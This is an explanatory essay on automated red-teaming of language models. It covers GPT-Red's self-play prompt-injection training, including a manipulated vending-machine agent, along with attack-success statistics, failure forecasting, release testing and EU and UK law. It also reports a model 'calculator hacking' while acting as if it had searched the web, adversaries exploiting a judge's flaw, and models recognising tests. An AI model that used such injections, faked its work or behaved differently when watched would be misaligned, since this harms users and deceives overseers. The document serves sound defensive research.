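Wallace and colleagues applied self-play on a much larger scale. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained mostly on prompt injection. In each round, the training program takes an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results, and picks one place where an outsider could have planted text, like an email or a web page. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the target send private data to an outside address. GPT-Red can test an attack on the target and revise it based on the result. The program then inserts GPT-Red's final version, lets the target continue the task and updates both models.

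GPT-Red receives a reward if its final attack achieves the goal, but not if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach. The target receives its reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task, so it gains little by stopping work whenever it reads something suspicious.

In early experiments with a single target, the adversary often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many targets with different strengths, so that it would look for each target's weaknesses. In one demonstration, an early version trained against nine fixed models, and the attacks it found on one model did not always work on the others.

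They also offer evidence that self-play did more than cycle through the same strategies. In the two-style game, a late adversary is no better against an old target than an early one. In a smaller self-play experiment, by contrast, later adversaries were almost always better against every version of the target. An adversary that trained alone did well mainly against the target it had trained on.

Errors by the judge can do more damage in co-training, because both models learn from them. One rule in GPT-Red's training environments banned Unicode symbols and pictograms, but the program that enforced it also counted Chinese characters as violations. Adversaries learned to exploit such ambiguities, in this case by asking the target to reply in Chinese. A target trained on that score would wrongly learn to avoid Chinese.

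#### The comparison with people

OpenAI compared how often GPT-Red and human testers succeeded in attacking GPT-5.1. The scenarios came from a 2025 prompt-injection competition and were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the human testers in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026).

Part of that gap comes from the testing tool, which let the attacker try attacks on the target and revise them. Without special training, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and much better with the tool. GPT-Red did better still with the same tool, so its training helped too. The comparison also used scenarios fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues warn that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

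In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

#### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI first trained GPT-Red through self-play, then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, the production model OpenAI wanted to protect. GPT-5.6 was not one of GPT-Red's partners in self-play.

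The headline claim is that GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier. This ratio doesn't show how often the model still fails, since a drop from 60% to 10% and one from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold. It doesn't isolate GPT-Red's contribution either, because the earlier model had probably also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, and the two models will have differed in other ways.

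The other published results vary widely:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| Attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning | 4.1% (94.8% for GPT-5.1) |
| GPT-Red searching again in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Human attacks saved from the competition | None |
| Strong attacks and whole kinds of task kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

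The rates in the last row are far higher partly because OpenAI selected some of those attacks for their strength. It sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. Even at a 0.05% success rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. However, the tests in the competition's scenarios left out the safeguards that surround the model in a real product.

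OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that the model did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests. All of these results are self-reported, and OpenAI built the adversary, the target and most of the tests. It keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so outsiders cannot repeat the main experiments.

The best evidence that self-play itself helps comes from a controlled experiment on a smaller model. Wallace and colleagues trained copies of the same target against three adversaries: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its attacks, and one that trained alongside the target. The target trained with the third adversary improved fastest and was the most robust to attacks outside the training data.

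### Adversaries the target has not met

A target can be at equilibrium with the adversary it trained with and still be weak against another. Suppose we add a third style to the two-style game, and it succeeds 50% of the time whichever guard the target uses. If the adversary never finds this style, co-training can still settle at a 28.75% success rate, and neither model will appear to have anything left to learn. But a new adversary that uses the third style will succeed 50% of the time.

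Liu and colleagues tested for this with three attack methods that were not used in training. PAIR refines a single prompt over several attempts, AutoDAN searches for one by optimisation, and X-Teaming plans a multi-turn conversation. The table gives their success rates before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Target's size | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
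| 7 billion | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| 14 billion | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

All nine rates fell, so the targets had learned to resist more than their own attacks. But X-Teaming still succeeded at least 62% of the time. Self-RedTeam's adversary writes only one message per game, so the target never practised resisting pressure that builds over a conversation.

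AdvGRPO's gains were also smaller on unfamiliar attacks. With the larger adversary, harmful replies fell by 75% on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but by only 39% on DAN, whose prompts differ more from those in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the cause is the adversary's narrow range of attacks, and they suggest adding jailbreaks in other styles from outside sources.

For GPT-5.6, the encouraging results come from familiar adversaries or from attacks that could not adapt. GPT-Red supplied the attacks used in the model's training, so a new search by GPT-Red tests the model in new scenarios against the same adversary. The human attacks were new to the model, but they had been recorded beforehand, so their writers could not revise them when GPT-5.6 resisted. Wallace and colleagues describe no test in which a different adversary, human or trained, attacked the finished model and adapted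 to its replies. They acknowledge that GPT-Red has trained less on images, long conversations and ordinary jailbreaks, so a new adversary might do best to start there.

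## What a search result supports before release

Suppose an adversary attacks a new image service for a week and finds almost nothing. The developer would like to conclude that the service is ready to release. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The output criterion covers the failures that would make release a mistake.
2. The judge recognises those failures.
3. The search was strong enough to find failures that exist.
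4. The developer tested the system that it will release.
5. Users will send prompts like the ones in the test.

The developer must also decide how many failures are tolerable, because no search can determine that. A developer might accept one misspelled sign in 1,000 pictures but not one leaked identity number in a million replies.

Showing that failures exist takes much less evidence than showing that they don't. A single failure confirmed by people proves that the tested system can fail, even if the search was weak or the prompt unusual.

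### The five premises

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine ten prompts about political activities that an earlier study had treated as violating OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that answering one of them would clearly have violated the policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A criterion that counts all ten as violations makes a model look worse than it is. Before release, a criterion that is too narrow is the more serious problem, because a search can't report a kind of harm that its criterion leaves out.

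Developers cannot list every harm in advance, but they can examine outputs without a list, as Casper and colleagues did before training their classifiers. Microsoft's red team likewise uses its findings to define new kinds of harm. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used an automated auditor to search simulated conversations for unfamiliar misbehaviour. It found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This behaviour was fairly common and was found in retrospect, so this single case is weak evidence that an audit would catch a rare one.

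A search can also find no failures because the judge misses them. In Tan and colleagues' study, a panel of automated judges missed 42% of the harmful replies to harmless-looking requests. At that rate, the true number of failures is about 1.7 times the number the judge correctly flags. A developer can estimate a judge's miss rate by mixing failures that people have confirmed into the outputs and counting how many the judge flags, but the estimate applies only to failures that resemble the confirmed ones.

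The third premise is the hardest to establish, because a search can find nothing either when the target is robust or when the adversary is weak. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a serious weakness. If the search would find such a weakness 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 9%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, the chance is still 41%. Three published attacks had a success rate of zero on DALL·E 3 before the search in *RISE* succeeded with 13.3% of its prompts for nudity. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, add that an optimiser can search the wrong kind of prompt or stop at a poor solution.

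When a search finds no failures, the best response is a positive control, in which the developer runs the same search, with the same budget, on a model with a known weakness of similar difficulty. If the search finds that weakness nine times in ten, its failure to find one in the new model is some evidence that the model has no such weakness. But the developer has to choose which weaknesses to plant, and the new model may have one that nobody thought to plant.

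A released system can differ greatly from the tested one even when the model's weights are identical. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the released model produced 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live service. Without those differences, their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

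A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. An adversary's prompts are often stranger than standard test prompts, so they may be just as easy to detect. To limit both problems, a developer can place the adversary's prompts in realistic conversations and test the complete product, including its filters, tools and hidden instructions. The developer can then repeat the test whenever any of these parts changes.

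The fifth premise is usually false for a learned adversary, because it looks for prompts that users rarely send. This matters little for a claim about determined attackers, who will also be searching. But to claim how often customers will see a garbled sign, testers need prompts from the deployment distribution or a way to correct for not having them.

### What the counts mean

Suppose each output from a prompt has an independent 5% chance of failing. If the tester generates three outputs and counts a success when any of them fails, the attack success rate is

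$$1 - 0.95^3 = 14.3\%$$

although the model is exactly as good as before. It isn't possible to convert a published rate of this kind back into a rate per output without knowing how the failures are spread. If 5% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the average output still fails 5% of the time, but counting any of three also gives 5%.

A result of zero failures needs similar care. If a share p of outputs fail, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is

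$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so no failures in 3,000 draws gives an upper bound of about 0.1% with 95% confidence. On a service that receives 100 million prompts a day, 0.1% would be 100,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the developer would need three million draws without a failure.

The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. If they all came from an adversary that writes about shop signs, it doesn't cover prompts about birthday cakes. The draws must also be independent. A tester who generates 100 outputs from each of 30 prompts has 3,000 outputs but only 30 draws from the distribution. If none of the 30 prompts ever fails, up to 9.5% of prompts in the distribution could still fail.

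An adversary's search log can't be used to calculate the bound, because each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones. The developer can instead freeze the adversary after training and draw a new set of prompts from it. The bound then applies to the failure rate on that adversary's prompts, which may be what the developer wants to know about attackers, but not to the failure rate for ordinary users.

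### Correcting for the adversary's choice of prompts

In the first section's example, users meet a failure on 0.67% of their prompts. An adversary with β at 0.05 concentrates on the rare kind and gets failures from 39% of its prompts. A statistical method called importance sampling can in principle recover the first number from the second adversary's results. It multiplies each failure by how much more or less often users send that prompt than the adversary does:

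$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{users}}(x_i)}{p_\theta(x_i)}\, s(x_i,y_i)$$

Here s is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 prompts from this adversary, the calculation is:

| Kind of prompt | Adversary's share | Weight | Expected failures | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3.0% | 30.3 | 0.03 | 0.09% |
| Less common | 0.4% | 20.7 | 0.09 | 0.18% |
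| Rare | 96.6% | 0.01 | 386 | 0.40% |
| All | 100% | – | 386 | 0.67% |

The total is right only as an average over many tests. In about 89% of tests with 1,000 prompts, the adversary finds no failure of the common or less common kinds, and the estimate is near 0.4%. If it finds one failure of the less common kind, that failure's large weight raises the estimate to about 2.5%, so hardly any single test gives an estimate close to 0.67%.

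A gentler adversary, with β at 0.1, estimates the failure rate with a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.26 for 1,000 prompts drawn at random from users. The adversary in the table finds the most failures of the three methods but gives the least precise estimate, with a standard error of 0.80 percentage points.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. If the sampling method rarely visits some of the cases that matter, their weights can become extremely large and the estimate can collapse, even when the sample contains many failures. Mode collapse hides the problem, because an adversary that writes only the rare kind will always give an estimate near 0.4%, with no sign in its results that other failures are missing.

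The developer must also know how often users send each prompt. This is nearly impossible to know for an exact sentence, but the developer can use logs to find how common each kind of prompt is. The developer can then measure the failure rate for each kind and weight it by that kind's share of prompts. This again gives 0.67%, provided the developer knows all the kinds. The shares can also change, and if a popular post raised the rare kind's share from 1% to 5%, the users' failure rate would rise from 0.67% to about 2.3%.

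The same correction works on outputs, which helps when a single prompt causes failures too rarely to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a less safe version of a language model by shifting its internal activations. They sample replies from that version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs white-box access to the target model.

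Angell and colleagues also show why one reply per prompt is a poor test. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most predictable reply, but with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 random replies. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. With so many replies per request, even a low rate of false alarms from the judge could greatly inflate the higher figures.

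### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Jones and colleagues, at Anthropic and elsewhere, tried to use a small test in which nothing went wrong to predict how often the worst prompt in a large deployment would fail. Their method relies on the fact that prompts that produce only safe replies in a test can still have different failure rates. One may fail once in a thousand replies and another once in a billion.

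Let q(n) be the failure rate that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

$$-\log q(n) \approx C\, n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten prompts with the highest failure rates. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure rate of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 0.1%. The negative logarithms are 9.21 and 6.91, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies the value by 0.75. Continuing the pattern gives a failure rate of about 0.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000, 2% for the worst in 100,000 and 5% for the worst in a million.

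The tests of the method mainly used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest failure rate of any request in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts were badly wrong. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, because that is quick to compute. In a smaller test with freely written replies, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

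The forecasts can also help plan a search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap adversary or fewer from an expensive one. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts led to the right choice 79% of the time.

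All this assumes that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how a test can miss a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. Extrapolating from the other prompts can't reveal the dangerous ones, because their failure rates may be unrelated to those of the rest. On real user messages marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum's forecast of how likely a reply was to begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models they tested.

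One proposal is to train the model so that forecasts of how bad its worst prompts will be become accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A developer could more easily combine forecasting with a learned adversary, which may find a kind of prompt that the sample missed. Forecasting can then estimate how bad the worst prompts of that kind will be, but neither method helps with a kind that both miss.

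Replaying real conversations, unlike searching for failures, estimates how often known failures will occur. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. A fixed set of prompts that had previously caused failures predicted it correctly only 54% of the time. This is good evidence that a collection of difficult prompts is a poor guide to what ordinary users will experience, even when real users wrote the prompts.

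Replay had a less clear advantage in predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did about as well overall as simply assuming that each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. Replay can also miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. A new feature may also cause failures that no old conversation would trigger.

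### Comparing attack success rates

A developer may compare attack success rates to learn whether a new model is safer than the last one, or whether its own adversary is better than a published one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison is valid only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and measure it accurately.

One paper examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, the gradient-guided search. The new method generated 392 replies to each request, chose the most promising one and counted a success if that reply was harmful. GCG got only one reply for each request. If every reply had just a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time, so the gap could come entirely from the number of tries.

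Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request to Llama 2 7B 50 times without any attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which allowed about as many tries, the best method reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference is weak evidence that the jailbreak worked better than repetition. Before crediting an adversary with a discovery, a developer should measure how often plain repetition succeeds with the same number of tries.

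The judge can distort a comparison even when it is equally accurate on both models. If α is the true failure rate, t the share of failures the judge catches and f the share of sound outputs it wrongly flags, the expected attack success rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models truly fail on half of the attacks. On the first model's replies, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of sound replies. On the second model's replies, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each model, but the measured failure rate is 46% for the first and 60% for the second. The developer therefore has to check the judge against human ratings separately for every model it compares. With reliable values of t and f for each model, it can also solve the formula for α and compare the corrected rates.

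### From finds to a release test

Google's guide for developers sets out a four-step workflow. First, developers write down what the product must not do and how people will use it, including unusual uses. They then assemble test prompts, either from existing collections or by writing a few dozen examples for each kind of failure and having a program produce more. Next, they generate outputs and label them. Classifiers can do most of the labelling, but people should check uncertain cases, especially for loosely defined criteria such as hate speech. Finally, developers report the results and use them to improve the model or its filters.

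An adversarial test can show which policy violations are possible and whether a repair made them harder to provoke. For the reasons above, it can't by itself measure how likely the model is to violate policy. The guide suggests that the results can inform a launch by measuring that likelihood, but it also says the test prompts shouldn't mirror ordinary use, because their purpose is to provoke failures.

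A developer can check repairs over time by turning the prompts an adversary finds into a fixed test set, as *AutoRed* does. Its adversary writes prompts from the point of view of many invented characters, which makes them more varied than rewrites of existing requests. A verifier model predicts how many of six small language models would give a harmful reply, so the search doesn't have to run all six every time. The 820 prompts predicted to get harmful replies from all six models went into a hard set, and the 6,342 predicted to get them from five went into a medium set.

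The prompts transferred well to larger models. On *AutoRed*'s hard set, GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 82% of prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 44%, while no model, including the same version of GPT-4o, exceeded 8% on any of four human-written sets. The models date from 2024 and a single classifier judged every reply, so the figures are mainly useful as evidence of transfer. They also show how much a fixed set's result depends on who chose the prompts.

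A fixed set of prompts lets the developer repeat the same test, with the same judge and counting rule, after every change to the model. The set becomes less useful once its prompts enter the training data, and *AutoRed* cites evidence that this happens to public test sets. The developer should keep some finds private and divide finds between training and testing by cause. If 50 near-copies of one prompt are divided at random, training on half of them will fix the other half, and the test will show an improvement that may not extend to other prompts. OpenAI's failure rates for GPT-5.6 were much higher on kinds of task that the company had kept out of training, which suggests how large the gap between trained and untrained kinds can be.

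A release test could then use fresh prompts from real traffic to estimate how often users will meet a failure, the fixed set to detect old faults that have returned, and a new search to look for faults that neither contains. Combining the three results into one score would hide the information each provides.

### What the law requires and forbids

Since August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial tests in order to identify and reduce that risk. Systemic risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, for example through serious effects on public health or safety. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory text, says that evaluation should take place in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that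 testers may be internal or independent. Article 55 does not set a maximum attack success rate.

Other rules ban certain systems outright. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two additions to the Act's list of prohibited practices. The first covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and the second covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

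These bans can apply to general-purpose image and video models. They cover a provider if its system is meant to produce such material or, Lewis Silkin explains, if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) described the second case, when negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, as putting a system on the market without reasonable safety measures.

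The prompts a learned adversary finds would be relevant evidence. A prompt that works in most attempts suggests that the outcome is reproducible, and a developer with a file of such prompts can hardly call the outcome unforeseeable. Skipping the search to avoid creating such evidence would be a poor strategy, because outsiders can run the same search, and a developer that never tested its safeguards will have trouble showing that they were reasonable. The exact boundary of the bans is uncertain because the Commission's guidelines on them are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

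When developers test whether a generator can produce child abuse imagery, a successful search creates illegal material. The EU ban allows a defence for people who do not act "without right", but how it applies depends on the law of each member state (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A developer with testers in several countries therefore can't assume that the defence applies to all of them in the same way.

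The UK has created a specific legal route for this testing. In November 2025, the government told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested for such imagery, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) set out a testing defence covering child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page.

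The defence doesn't protect everyone who claims to be testing. For child abuse imagery, the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power for the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to possess image generators for purposes such as testing. A developer needs to be covered by that permission before it starts testing.

US federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. A US developer should check with lawyers what it may generate before it runs any search. Without generating any images, a developer in any country can test whether its text filter blocks requests for this material. This leaves the image model untested, and a learned adversary that depends on scored images can't test it without authorisation.

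### Publishing the finds

Publication lets outsiders check a developer's claims by looking for judge errors and repeating the attack. They can also test their own models, which may have the same weakness.

The main argument against publishing is that attackers can use working prompts immediately, while developers need time to fix their models. When prompts transfer to other models, the arguments for and against publishing both become stronger. *AutoRed*'s prompts worked on models that were not used in the search, so publishing them would have helped several developers but also given attackers prompts to try on all of those developers' models. Publication also makes the prompts less useful as a test, because developers can block them or train on them.

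For failures of clarity, the case for publishing everything is strong, because a prompt that makes a model misspell a sign is almost useless to an attacker. For dangerous or illegal content, developers should usually withhold the working prompts and outputs and privately give the affected companies what they need for repairs. They can still publish the criterion, how well the judge agreed with people, the number of tries, the counting rule and the kinds of failure they found. Those details would answer most of Chouldechova and colleagues' questions about a success rate without giving anyone a working attack.

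A developer can also publish its predicted failure rates before release and compare them with the rates observed afterwards, as Williams and colleagues recommend. Outsiders can make rougher predictions. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of OpenAI's private conversations, the average error in predicted failure rates rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is accurate enough to challenge a developer whose published rate is too low by a factor of ten, at least for common failures in ordinary chat.
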